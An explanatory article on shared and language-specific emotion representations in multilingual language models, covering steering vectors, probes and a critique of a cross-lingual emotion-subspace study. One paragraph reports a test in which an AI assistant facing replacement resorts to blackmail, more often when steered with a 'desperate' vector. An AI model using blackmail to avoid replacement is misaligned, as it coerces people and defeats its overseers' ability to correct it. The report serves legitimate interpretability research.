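# Shared and language-specific emotion representations in multilingual language models

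## What a shared or language-specific emotion representation is and how it is measured

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained on writing in many languages to predict text piece by piece. It can usually recognise that a Spanish complaint is angry or a Hindi message is joyful, and it can write in either mood on request. It does both by arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Researchers can record those lists while the model runs and look for the part that varies with emotion.

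An emotion representation is whatever in a model's activations varies with the emotion that a text expresses. The term does not imply that the model feels anything. A model might use one set of internal directions for anger, joy and fear in every language, or a separate set for each language. It might also have a single set that is essentially English and convert other languages into it. The difference matters in practice because a distress detector built from English text will work in Hindi only as far as the two languages share a representation. If the shared representation is essentially English, it may lose distinctions that Hindi speakers draw and English speakers do not.

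### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the token's list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's list. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation (or hidden state). In Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, an activation has 4,096 numbers and the stack has 32 layers.

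A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If angry texts are consistently on one side of other texts in that space, the arrow pointing to that side is an emotion direction, or emotion vector, for anger. The few directions that together separate several emotions span an emotion subspace. The linear representation hypothesis is the more general idea that models store concepts as directions.

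The choice of layer matters when comparing emotion representations across languages. The first layers are close to the input tokens and the last layers are close to the output words, both of which differ between languages, so the middle layers are the natural place to look for any shared representation.

### The sentiment direction of 2023

Sentiment, the plain contrast between positive and negative, is a simpler case than emotion, and it shows the method well. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models. They wrote template film reviews with a slot for a positive or negative adjective and recorded the activation at that adjective. With $P$ the positive reviews, $N$ the negative ones and $a_x$ the activation for review $x$, the simplest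 of their five methods is the mean difference:

$$d = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} a_x \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} a_x$$

The other four methods were clustering, principal component analysis, a linear classifier, and a procedure that trains the direction to change the model's answer as much as possible. All five methods gave similar directions. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, their cosine similarities (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle) ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, compared with 0.02 or less for a random direction.

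They also tested whether the model uses the direction. On film-review phrases that Pythia-1.4B classified correctly, they replaced the activation's component along the direction with the value from a phrase of opposite sentiment. This flipped 53.5% of the answers with the trained direction, compared with 17.4% with the mean-difference direction and 0.6% with a random direction. Removing the trained direction from every token at every layer of Pythia-2.8B reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%; random guessing would give 50%.

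The only non-English test was a visual inspection, which gave a hint of sharing but no numerical measure of it. The researchers took a direction found from 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives, projected the opening of *Harry Potter* in French onto it, and coloured each token by the result. The colours made intuitive sense in intermediate layers. The main text shows Pythia-1.4B, but the appendix names Pythia-2.8B as the smallest model with hints of generalisation to other languages. The pattern was missing from the first couple of layers, probably, the researchers thought, because the models split French words into poor fragments. None of the models was very good at French.

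Tigges and colleagues wondered whether they had found a universal sentiment direction or only the main component of several task-specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses a related question and tries to find what usage adds to a shared sentiment direction. It uses sentence pairs that keep the event fixed while sentiment and usage vary. A multilingual study needs a similar design, with language varied instead of usage.

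### How to make an emotion vector

Full emotions need a slightly different recipe, because there are more than two of them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published one for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, listed 171 emotion words and had the model write stories about a character who feels each one: 12 stories on each of 100 topics, so 1,200 per emotion. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms. They then ran the stories through the model, recorded the residual stream at each layer, and averaged over the tokens of each story from the fiftieth onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $m_e$ is the mean activation over all stories for emotion $e$, and there are $E$ emotions, the vector is

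$$v_e = m_e - \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e'} m_{e'}$$

The subtraction is the important step because it cancels everything the stories have in common, such as being narrative prose and being in English. Subtracting the mean of the other 170 emotions instead gives the same direction, only slightly longer. Finally, the researchers collected activations on neutral dialogues, found the main directions in which those vary, and removed them from the emotion vectors. They report that this mostly reduces noise and that the raw vectors lead to the same qualitative findings.

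These vectors affect behaviour. In one test scenario, the model acts as a company's assistant and learns that it faces replacement and that the manager responsible is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of trials. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. The researchers stress that such results do not imply any subjective experience.

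The study's story prompts, test scenarios and steering prompts are in English, and no experiment compares one language with another. The researchers list the five output tokens that each of twelve emotion vectors promotes most. Those for "surprised" include "shock", "stun" and 震, a character that occurs in Chinese and Japanese words for shaking and shock. One token out of sixty is not evidence of a shared representation, but it does show that the English-derived vector promotes a foreign character with the right meaning.

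Recipes differ between research groups, and the differences matter later. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, started from GoEmotions, a collection of 211,225 human-written texts with labels for 27 emotions plus neutral. They took the activation at the last token only and subtracted the mean of the neutral texts:

$$v_e = \text{mean}(h \mid e) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{neutral})$$

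With this baseline, every emotion vector includes the general difference between emotional and neutral text. This common component makes all emotions look more alike, and it could also make two languages look more alike even if they share nothing specific to anger or joy.

Psychologists often describe emotions by two continuous dimensions, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated or intense it is). Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger is high in arousal and sadness is low. James Russell's 1980 circumplex model places emotions roughly in a circle around these two axes. Similar dimensions appear in language models. The direction along which the 171 Claude vectors differ most correlates with human valence ratings at 0.81, and the second correlates with arousal ratings at 0.66. Sun and colleagues fitted the two axes directly in Llama 3.1-8B, and the results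 correlated with the model's own ratings of the emotion labels at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. For 44,728 single English words, the correlation with human ratings was lower, at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal.

Valence is therefore more robust than arousal, and a study that finds "shared emotion" across languages may have found mainly shared valence. Arousal also depends more on the text used to measure it. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues recovered valence in two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. The correlation for arousal reached 0.45 with stories written by Gemma, but no more than 0.21 with stories written by Apertus. Valence was strong in Gemma's early layers and collapsed towards the later ones, while in Apertus it was absent early and emerged midway, so two studies that each use one layer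 from different models may not be using comparable layers.

### Three hypotheses and a mixed case

Let $v_e^{L}$ be the vector for emotion $e$ in language $L$. Under the first hypothesis, the model has one language-neutral space, so $v_{\text{anger}}^{L}$ is the same for French, Hindi and English, and no language has a special role. Under the second, the model also has one space, but it is centred on English, and the model converts other languages into the representation it learned mostly from English. Under the third, each language has its own vectors, unrelated to those of other languages.

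| Measure | One language-neutral space | One English-centred space | Separate representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of vectors for the same emotion | High for every pair of languages | Highest for pairs that include English | No higher than for unrelated emotions |
| A classifier trained in one language, tested in another | Works about equally well for all pairs | Works best to or from English | Performs at chance |
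| Overlap of emotion neurons | Well above chance for every pair | Largest with English | At chance |
| Adding one language's vector while the model writes another | Works for all pairs | English vector works widely, perhaps with English associations | Little or no specific effect |

Good transfer from English to French fits the first two columns equally well, so pairs without English, such as French and Hindi, are especially informative. Even these pairs are not conclusive, because models have usually seen far more English than any other language, and an English vector may do better simply because the model handles English text more precisely. If the conversion into an English-centred space were perfect, none of these comparisons would reveal it. Detecting it would require other evidence, such as results from the logit lens, a method that shows which words the model would predict from an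 intermediate activation.

Most real results fall between the columns. The mixed case is that a language's vector is the sum of a shared component and a language-specific remainder:

$$v_e^{L} = s_e + r_e^{L}$$

The useful question is how large the shared and language-specific parts are for each emotion at each layer. The answer depends partly on the measurement method.

### The measures, on a small example

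Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers, and suppose its average activations for joyful and sad texts are these:

| Language | Joyful texts | Sad texts | Mean of both | Joy vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (5, 3) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |
| French | (4, 10) | (2, 6) | (3, 8) | (1, 2) |

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

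$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of the two joy vectors is $(2\cdot1 + 1\cdot2)/(\sqrt5\cdot\sqrt5) = 0.8$, so they are similar but not identical. As in the mixed case, both vectors contain a shared part, (1.5, 1.5), and a language-specific remainder, which is (0.5, −0.5) for English and (−0.5, 0.5) for French.

The cosine depends heavily on which mean one subtracts. In this example, French activations are much higher in the second coordinate for every emotion, so this difference reflects the language rather than the emotion. Subtracting each language's own mean removes the difference, and the joy representations look mostly shared. Subtracting the mean over both languages, (3, 5), leaves it in. The joy vectors then become (2, −2) and (1, 5), their cosine falls to −0.55, and the representations look opposed.

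Whether a cosine is high depends on the baseline. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 between an emotion's directions in two languages would be weak similarity but far above chance. Real activations are concentrated in fewer directions, so a better baseline is the cosine between *different* emotions across the same two languages.

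A related measure computes the cosines between all pairs of emotion vectors within each language and checks whether the two tables of cosines match. A match alone doesn't prove that the languages share emotion directions, because they could have the same pattern of similarities in separate parts of the space. Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar case within English dialogues. The vectors for the present speaker's emotions were nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's, although the pattern of similarities among the 171 emotions was much the same in both sets.

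Probe transfer measures how well a simple classifier, usually linear, works on a target language after being trained on activations from a source language. In the example, an English probe might compute $2x_1 + x_2$ and label a text joyful when the result exceeds 8. This separates joyful English texts, which score 13, from sad ones, which score 3. Joyful French texts score 18 and sad ones 10, so the probe labels both as joyful and its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. But it still ranks joyful French texts above sad ones. Subtracting the score of the French mean, 14, changes the scores to +4 and −4, which a threshold of 0 separates perfectly. Poor transfer may therefore reflect a language offset that this simple correction would remove. Good transfer shows that the two languages share some usable information, but it can occur even with a cosine well below 1.

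Neuron overlap works with single units. Researchers select the neurons whose activity differs most between one emotion and the others, do so separately in each language, and compare the sets $A$ and $B$ with the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two sets of 100 neurons with 50 in common have an index of 50/150, or 0.33, which sounds lower than "half". If the sets are unrelated picks of 1% of all neurons, one should expect about 0.005. The cutoff matters a great deal. Treat the two coordinates of the example as two neurons and keep only the one that separates joy from sadness best. English keeps the first coordinate and French the second, so the index is 0 although the cosine is 0.8. Keep both and it is 1. Overlap is informative about which units stand out, and a direction spread thinly over many units can be shared without standing out in any of them. (Sparse autoencoders,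 networks that rewrite an activation as a few active features, offer other units to count.)

Steering is the one measure here that changes what the model does. One replaces the activation $h$ by $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and lets the model write. If $s$ is a score for the emotion in the output, from human raters or a separate classifier, the effect is

$$\Delta(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\big[s \mid h+\alpha v\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[s \mid h\big]$$

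Sun and colleagues, for example, used their valence axis to raise the valence of English output by 0.75 and lower it by 0.73 on a five-point scale. Across languages, the natural comparison is between the effect of the source language's vector and that of the target language's own. These effects can differ even when the vectors have a high cosine. Suppose the French vector is (1, 2) and the English one is (2, 1), which gives a cosine of 0.8. If the later layers make French output more joyful in proportion to an activation's component along (1, 2), the French vector contributes 5 and the English one 4, or 80% as much. If they respond to (−1, 2) instead, the French vector contributes 3 and the English one 0. There is a hint of this in the sentiment study, where the mean difference and the trained direction had a cosine of 0.87 in GPT-2 small, but one flipped three times as many answers as the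 other in Pythia-1.4B.

### Why decoding does not prove use

Cosines, probes and neuron counts measure information that a researcher can extract, but the model itself may not rely on it. Text about emotions contains a lot of easily extracted information, as Barenholtz (2026) showed in *World Properties without World Models* using static word vectors, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Barenholtz used 709 stories that another model had written from Anthropic's prompt, because Anthropic had not released its own. He averaged the word vectors in each story, ignoring word order, and then applied the same averaging recipe. On held-out topics, the resulting directions separated twelve emotions with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. AUC is the chance that a story with the right emotion scores higher than a story with another, so guessing gives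 0.5. The stories never named the emotion and no language model had processed them at that stage, but stories about the same emotion, such as grief, share enough vocabulary to be told apart from the others.

Barenholtz found that language models still have clear advantages over word vectors on several tests, and did not include steering results in the comparison. But the comparison shows that a successful emotion probe needs a baseline. The baseline is less obvious across languages, because word vectors trained separately on English and French do not share coordinates, so a probe trained on the English vectors cannot be used on the French ones. Transfer inside a multilingual model therefore requires some alignment that the model has learned. That alignment could be word by word rather than more abstract, with the token embeddings of *triste* and *sad* already close before the first layer.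 Running the same test on the token embeddings would help to rule that out.

High accuracy can also mislead when the test data resemble the training data. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to detect emotions that a speaker has but may not show. On held-out dialogues from the same generator, it chose correctly among 15 emotions between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the scenario (chance is 7%). But the natural documents that activated it most had little discernible emotional content in the activating passages, so it had probably learned quirks of the synthetic dialogues. Multilingual studies run the same risk whenever the test set is a translation of the training set, because translation preserves topics and templates as well as emotion.

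The same researchers also found that the correlation between emotion-vector activation and Claude's preferences among activities stayed about the same across layers, whereas steering with the vectors changed those preferences strongly only in the middle layers. A probe would therefore have found the information in layers where adding the vector had little effect.

Steering is also an imperfect test because its results depend on the strength used. Strong steering pushes activations into regions that normal text never reaches, and at high strengths Claude began to lose the content of the request along with its neutral tone. An English vector that does nothing in French may therefore have been applied too weakly, while a change in French output that appears only at high strength may reflect damage rather than a shared emotion representation. Researchers usually separate these cases by trying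 several strengths and using random vectors of the same length as a control.

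## An emotion subspace built from synthetic sentences and tested across languages

If a model represents emotions in one subspace for all languages, directions found in English text should also organise the emotions in Spanish tweets and Hindi stories. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, tested this on five models: the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1-8B and OLMo 2, and the instruct model Ministral 8B. (A base model is trained only to predict text, and an instruct model is trained further to follow requests.) In their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they conclude that the results indicate "a universal emotional subspace". The results are compatible with a shared subspace, but several of the measures might give similar results without one.

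### Rewritten Wikipedia passages

The emotion directions come from synthetic English text. For an earlier paper, *Reading with Intent*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) collected 370,920 English passages from Wikipedia and had language models rewrite them in eleven tones: anger, condescension, disgust, envy, excitement, fear, happiness, humour, sadness, sarcasm and surprise. One of five models, picked at random, wrote each version so that no single model's style would dominate. This produced about 3.6 million passages. The later study reports results for eight of these tones plus neutral.

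Rewriting keeps the facts roughly constant while the emotion changes. To find the directions along which the rewritten texts differ, Reichman and colleagues used singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for finding the main directions of variation in a set of points. They averaged the activations over all tokens of a text, which gives one vector $h_i$ for text $i$. They then subtracted the mean $\bar h$ of all texts, stacked the results as the rows of a matrix $H$, and factored it:

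$$H = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are orthogonal directions in activation space, ordered by their values in $\Sigma$, which measure how much the texts vary along each direction. The first $k$ columns, $V_k$, span the subspace, and a text's position in it is $V_k^\top(h_i-\bar h)$. The researchers kept 50 directions when comparing datasets and 40 when steering.

SVD finds the directions along which activations vary most, without using the emotion labels, so the researchers rely on emotion being the main systematic difference between the texts. But the passages also cover hundreds of thousands of topics. If topic moved activations further along one axis than emotion did along another, the first direction would capture topic. Subtracting the mean of each passage's rewrites would remove most of the topic variation, but the researchers describe only one mean for the whole set. Some of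 the 50 directions may therefore have little to do with emotion.

The leading directions seem to encode emotion. Reichman and colleagues ranked the emotions by their average position along each direction and compared the rankings between layers. In Llama base, the mean rank correlations for the first three directions were 0.87, 0.83 and 0.80. Some of this stability is expected, because each layer only adds an update to the residual stream and most of the earlier content carries over.

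The synthetic emotions are also easy to tell apart. In Llama base, 75% of the neurons in an average layer could each separate one of six basic emotions from all others with an AUC above 0.9. For sadness, the share was 98%. The researchers take this as evidence that emotion information is spread widely through the network. The result may also mean the texts differ in something coarse, such as the stock phrases models use when asked for sad prose. Sofroniew and colleagues had a similar problem with synthetic dialogues, so tests on human writing are important.

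### Comparing human-written datasets with the synthetic one

Reichman and colleagues used eight datasets of human writing with emotion labels. One of them, EmoEvent, has English and Spanish parts, making nine sets of texts in total. They count five languages, but there are six including English. They chose languages that have good emotion datasets and that Llama 3.1 officially supports.

| Dataset | Texts | Stress-2, base | Probe accuracy, base | Probe accuracy, instruct |
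|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Emotions | English Reddit comments | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| CARER | English tweets | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| SemEval-2007 | English news headlines | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| EmoEvent (English) | English tweets | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| EmoEvent (Spanish) | Spanish tweets | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Emotions in Drama | German plays, 18th and 19th centuries | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
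| Bhaav | Hindi short stories | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| MultiEmotions-It | Italian YouTube and Facebook comments | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| EmoTextToKids | French journalism and encyclopedia texts for children | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

The figures in the table are for Llama 3.1-8B. Stress-2 measures mismatch between distances, and lower is better.

Their simplest measure is centroid cosine. A centroid is the average activation of all texts with one emotion label in one dataset. The researchers took the cosine between centroids for the same emotion, such as those of fearful Hindi texts and fearful synthetic texts, then averaged over emotions and layers.

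They also fitted a linear map $W$ from the activations for a human-written dataset, $Y$, to those for the synthetic sentences, $X$, by minimising $\|YW - X\|_F^2$. The error was about the same for English and other languages (1.81 for both in Llama base). But a linear map can rotate and stretch the space, so the error could be low even if two languages use different directions.

Stress and distortion compare distances. Let $D_{ij}$ be the distance between texts $i$ and $j$ in one dataset and $D'_{ij}$ the distance between their counterparts in the other. Then

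$$\text{Stress-2} = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(D_{ij}-D'_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j}D_{ij}^2}, \qquad \text{average distortion} = \text{mean of } \frac{D'_{ij}}{D_{ij}}$$

Average distortion can be close to the ideal of 1 even when the shape has changed. If three synthetic texts lie 3, 4 and 5 units apart and their Hindi counterparts are all 4 units apart, a triangle with unequal sides has become equilateral, yet average distortion is 1.04 and stress-2 is only (1 + 0 + 1)/50, or 0.04. High stress can also come from a difference of scale alone. If the Hindi distances were 6, 8 and 10, the triangle would keep its shape but double in size, and stress would rise to 1 and average distortion to 2.

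The definition of a counterpart is a weak point. The Hindi stories are not translations of the Wikipedia passages, so Hindi and synthetic texts are matched only by emotion label, and the distance between two fearful texts depends on much besides fear.

### English and non-English results

The averages for English and for other languages are similar in most models:

| Model | Centroid cosine | Stress-2 | Average distortion | Probe accuracy |
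|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.47 / 0.40 |
| Llama instruct | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.78 / 1.01 | 0.40 / 0.45 |
| OLMo base | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.59 / 0.61 | 1.46 / 1.35 | 0.42 / 0.45 |
| OLMo instruct | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.32 / 0.43 | High in 47% / 51% of layers | 0.47 / 0.45 |
| Ministral | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.21 / 0.24 | 1.11 / 1.18 | 0.39 / 0.45 |

In each cell, the English figure comes first. The spread is large, with a standard deviation for the Llama base cosine of 0.13 in English and 0.12 in the other languages. No gap in centroid cosine is larger than 0.05.

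OLMo is the exception, because distortion in its instruct version was so high on all nine sets of texts that the researchers gave the share of badly distorted layers instead of an average. That share ranged from 34% for the French texts to 78% for Hindi, with English Reddit comments at 63%. The researchers call the spaces that different datasets form in this model "essentially mutually unintelligible". They also write that OLMo's stress is lower before instruction tuning than after, but their tables show 0.60 for the base model and 0.38 for the instruct model.

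OLMo instruct nevertheless has centroid cosines of 0.90 and 0.89. Reichman and colleagues attribute this to centroids capturing overall alignment while distances capture finer detail. That may be right, but a measure that stays near 0.9 when the emotion spaces are supposedly incompatible is not a sensitive test of whether they are shared.

Stress has a similar problem, because it did not separate the emotion datasets from unrelated text. As a control, the researchers compared Llama instruct's synthetic subspace with its activations on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and found a stress-2 of 0.28. The emotion datasets in the same model ranged from 0.17 to 0.36, and both the English headlines (0.36) and the German plays (0.29) fitted worse than the maths problems. Average distortion did separate the control, at 29 compared with 0.52 to 1.04, but that range covers only five of the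 nine sets of texts. The other four had high distortion in 40% to 71% of layers, and the researchers published no average for them.

### What the probes learned from

Probe accuracy is potentially the strongest evidence, since a probe trained on English that works in Hindi must use something the two languages share. However, it is unclear whether the researchers trained and tested their probes in different languages. They write in the methods section that they trained linear classifiers on activations "projected into the synthetic emotional subspace" and evaluated them on human-written datasets, which could mean that they trained the probes on the English synthetic texts. But they also write that they used the synthetic texts only to find the directions, and that all probes used human-written datasets exclusively. In that case, they may have trained the Hindi probe on Hindi texts, and its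 success would show only that the 50 directions retain some information about emotion in Hindi, as even 50 random directions would.

They report that the probes perform above chance but don't give the chance level. Random guessing among the nine labels of their steering experiments would have an accuracy of about 0.11. If a dataset's labels are very unevenly distributed, always guessing the most common one could score much higher, so each dataset needs its own baseline.

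In four of the five models, accuracy on both the English and Spanish parts of EmoEvent is 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.01. This is chance level if there are nine labels. Llama base, however, scored 0.55 on the same tweets in English and 0.50 in Spanish. Since accuracy drops to the same chance value in both languages and in three model families, a label mismatch seems more likely than a loss of emotion information. Without EmoEvent, Llama instruct's averages rise from 0.40 and 0.45 to 0.50 and 0.54.

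If the Llama base figures measure transfer from English, they are decent evidence of partial sharing, because even the 0.29 for the German plays is well above the chance level of one in nine.

### Did the researchers centre the activations?

Reichman and colleagues subtracted the overall mean before the SVD, but they do not state whether they did so before taking centroid cosines. This matters a great deal because raw cosines can be high whether or not the emotions match. In the two-number example of the previous section, joyful texts had average activations of (5, 3) in English and (4, 10) in French, which have a cosine of 0.80. The cosine between joyful English and *sad* French, (2, 6), is almost as high, at 0.76. Subtracting each language's own mean changes the two values to 0.8 and −0.8.

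Real activations have the same problem because they tend to lie far from the origin in a common direction, a property called anisotropy. Ethayarajh argued in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) that every cosine should be compared with the average for randomly chosen words, because that average can exceed 0.95 in a sufficiently anisotropic layer. Timkey and van Schijndel later found in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine between any two tokens.

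The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose each centroid is the sum of a common offset and a part of its own, that these parts are at right angles to the offset and to each other, and that each is $r$ times as long as the offset. The cosine between any two centroids is then

$$\cos = \frac{1}{1+r^2}$$

With $r = 0.44$ this gives 0.84, and with $r = 0.25$ it gives 0.94. Centroids that share only the offset could therefore produce the figures reported for Llama. Such ratios are realistic. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports comparable ratios for the average activations of vocabulary items, with 0.6 to 0.7 in the deeper layers of Gemma-2 and 0.3 in the last layer of GPT-2. Emotion centroids average over many different words, so their ratio is probably smaller.

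Centring can remove nearly all of the similarity. In Pythia-160m, it reduced the mean cosine between the centres of unrelated clusters of activations from 0.362 to 0.002, according to *Ablating Archetypes* (2026). In Llama 3.2, it reduced the similarity in one of the comparisons in *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) from 0.88 to 0.06.

In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) instead subtracted the mean over 21 emotions before computing any cosines. He also reported the average cosine between twenty unrelated neutral sentences in each model, which ranged from 0.49 in an instruct version of Mistral 7B to 0.997 in the base version of Gemma-3 1B. These measurements were made within single models and did not compare languages, but they provide the kind of baseline needed to interpret centroid cosines.

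The figures in *Emotions Where Art Thou* look more like raw cosines than centred ones, although this is only a guess. Centred directions from Hindi stories and English headlines probably wouldn't match those from Wikipedia rewrites at 0.83 to 0.94 on average, particularly in OLMo instruct. Llama's results are harder to fit with this guess. Its cosines rise from 0.84 to 0.93 with instruction tuning, which greater anisotropy could explain, but Jeong found that instruction tuning barely changed anisotropy in Llama 3.1-8B. He used the last token rather than an average over tokens, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

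The measure that Reichman and colleagues define compares texts only with synthetic ones that express the same emotion. Also comparing, for example, fearful Hindi texts with happy synthetic ones would provide a baseline.

### Language and genre

The German data consist only of old plays, the Hindi data only of short stories, and the French data only of texts for children. A poor result for German may therefore reflect the archaic dialogue rather than the language. Genre clearly has a large effect. Within English, probe accuracy for Llama base ranges from 0.35 to 0.55, a gap nearly as wide as the one between German and Spanish, and accuracy on English tweets from CARER is slightly lower than on the Hindi stories.

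Reichman and colleagues argue that the variety is a strength, because alignment that persists from headlines to plays can't be an effect of style. Their argument depends on the alignment measures responding specifically to emotion. At least one of them doesn't, since the maths problems had lower stress than two of the emotion datasets.

Text length is another complication, because the synthetic texts have about two sentences of 26 words each, while the headlines have one sentence of about six words. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) explains that when activations are anisotropic, averaging over more tokens brings a text's vector closer to the common direction, so cosines rise with length whatever the content. The same content also takes different numbers of tokens in different languages. The length effect is probably weaker for centroids, which already average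 over many texts, than for the distances between individual texts used to compute stress and distortion.

EmoEvent is the only dataset that holds genre roughly constant across languages. In Llama base, results are slightly worse for the Spanish tweets than for the English ones, with stress of 0.17 against 0.15 and probe accuracy of 0.50 against 0.55. Stress is nearly equal for the two languages in both versions of OLMo, but in Ministral it is 0.25 for Spanish and 0.18 for English. These small differences are the study's best estimate of how much changing the language worsens the results, and they apply to one pair of closely related languages.

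### A trained steering module

Reichman and colleagues also tried to change which emotion a model perceives in a text. Adding a fixed vector is the usual way to steer, but they trained a small neural network for each target emotion. If $V_k$ holds the 40 leading directions, the network $f_e$ for emotion $e$ reads a text's position in the subspace and computes a shift within it:

$$h' = h + V_k\, f_e(V_k^\top h)$$

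The module acts only at layers where adding the emotion's centroid direction made texts with that emotion easier to separate from other texts.

The training loss has two parts. The first trains the module to raise the target word's score when the model is asked for the emotion of a text. The target must score higher than its synonyms by a margin of 0.5, and the target and its synonyms must score higher than all other emotion words by a margin of 10. The second part penalises changes to the model's final-layer activations, to keep the meaning of the text roughly the same.

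The researchers then counted how often the model's top answer was the target emotion. Steering raised Llama's average from 9% to 83% on English datasets and from 8% to 84% on non-English ones. OLMo reached 91% on English datasets and 86% on non-English ones. Ministral had the largest gap between the two, with 91% and 79%, and its non-English results were particularly weak for sadness (47%) and excitement (51%).

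A model gives one top answer per text, so its rates for the nine targets add up to at most 100% and average at most about 11%. The low starting values therefore do not mean that the models are bad at recognising emotions.

The researchers trained the intervention to change the model's own emotion label, then measured success by that same label. No human raters or separate classifiers judged whether text became sadder or angrier. The researchers give a few examples of rewritten sentences. In one, the French for "I knew that I was taking risks" becomes "Je crains que je prenais des risques", roughly "I fear that I was taking risks". The new sentence mentions fear, but it's ungrammatical and otherwise identical to the original. The target labels also seem to be English words. If the model answered in English for every language, the intervention could succeed by making the word "sad" more likely,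 without affecting how the model represents sadness in Hindi.

### Hindi stories and German plays

Hindi gave the weakest steering results of the non-English datasets. This table shows how often each model's top answer for the Hindi stories was the target emotion, before and after steering, in percent:

| Target | Llama | OLMo | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 9 → 100 | 32 → 53 | 14 → 30 |
| Happy | 0 → 51 | 0 → 28 | 14 → 10 |
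| Fear | 2 → 33 | 0 → 35 | 1 → 55 |
| Anger | 0 → 59 | 25 → 98 | 22 → 87 |
| Neutral | 52 → 98 | 40 → 96 | 46 → 82 |
| Disgust | 0 → 83 | 0 → 94 | 0 → 43 |
| Envy | 0 → 99 | 0 → 71 | 0 → 52 |
| Excitement | 0 → 58 | 0 → 45 | 1 → 10 |
| Surprise | 0 → 20 | 0 → 77 | 1 → 50 |
| Average | 7 → 67 | 11 → 66 | 11 → 46 |

Easy and hard emotions follow no consistent pattern. Llama scores perfectly on sadness and poorly on surprise, while OLMo does better on surprise than on sadness. Steering Ministral towards happiness made it choose that label slightly less often. Reichman and colleagues name envy and excitement as the difficult categories in Hindi, but envy reached 99% in Llama, where fear and surprise scored much lower.

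They attribute the Hindi results to limited training data, but a shortage of text can't explain Llama's results on English Reddit comments. Its average there was also 67%, and steering the comments towards fear had no effect (8% before and after).

Steering worked well on the German plays, with averages of 86% in Llama, 92% in OLMo and 91% in Ministral. Yet the plays had the lowest probe accuracy in Llama base and high distortion in most layers of three of the five models. Steering therefore works well even where the geometric measures suggest a poor match with the synthetic subspace.

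### Does the module find a shared structure or create one?

One explanation is that the module can work without a shared emotion structure. It is a nonlinear network trained separately for each emotion, and it only has to find a shift within 40 directions that changes the model's answer. If those directions influence the output at all, training may find such a shift whether or not they represent emotion.

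The researchers' own tests of variants of the method support the same conclusion. They used three cases: sadness in the French texts, anger in CARER and fear in Hindi. For fear in Hindi, the target emotion was chosen only 33% of the time with the standard settings. Raising the margin over other emotion words from 10 to 20 increased this to 100%, and lowering it to 1 reduced it to 4%. Changing the number of directions had erratic effects. With one direction, the rate for fear in Hindi fell from 2% to 0%. It was 100% with two directions, 29% with five, 81% with twenty and 30% with one hundred. The low Hindi scores therefore depend heavily on the training set-up and are little evidence of whether Llama has a usable representation of fear in Hindi. The high scores elsewhere are open to the same doubt.

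Training the same module in 40 random directions, or in directions taken from the maths problems, would be an informative control, but the published variants do not include it. If the module succeeded there too, steering would not be evidence for an emotion subspace. Adding a fixed vector is a harder test because less of the effect can be learned during training.

Even if a module found real structure, that would not show that the model normally uses it. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) found a related gap between structure and use in Mistral-7B. The model's internal arrangement of demographic groups matched real differences in survey opinion fairly well, with correlations up to 0.63, but replacing the entire identity in a prompt moved the predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. Researchers could test use directly by deleting the emotion subspace and checking whether the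 model still recognises emotions in each language, much as Tigges and colleagues did for English sentiment.

Even better controls would not justify calling the emotion subspace "universal". Every comparison in the study has the English synthetic texts on one side. The study never compares the emotion directions of Hindi stories with those of French texts, for example, so even perfect alignment would fit an English-centred space as well as a language-neutral one. The six languages in the datasets are also all Indo-European, which leaves languages such as Chinese, Arabic and Swahili untested.

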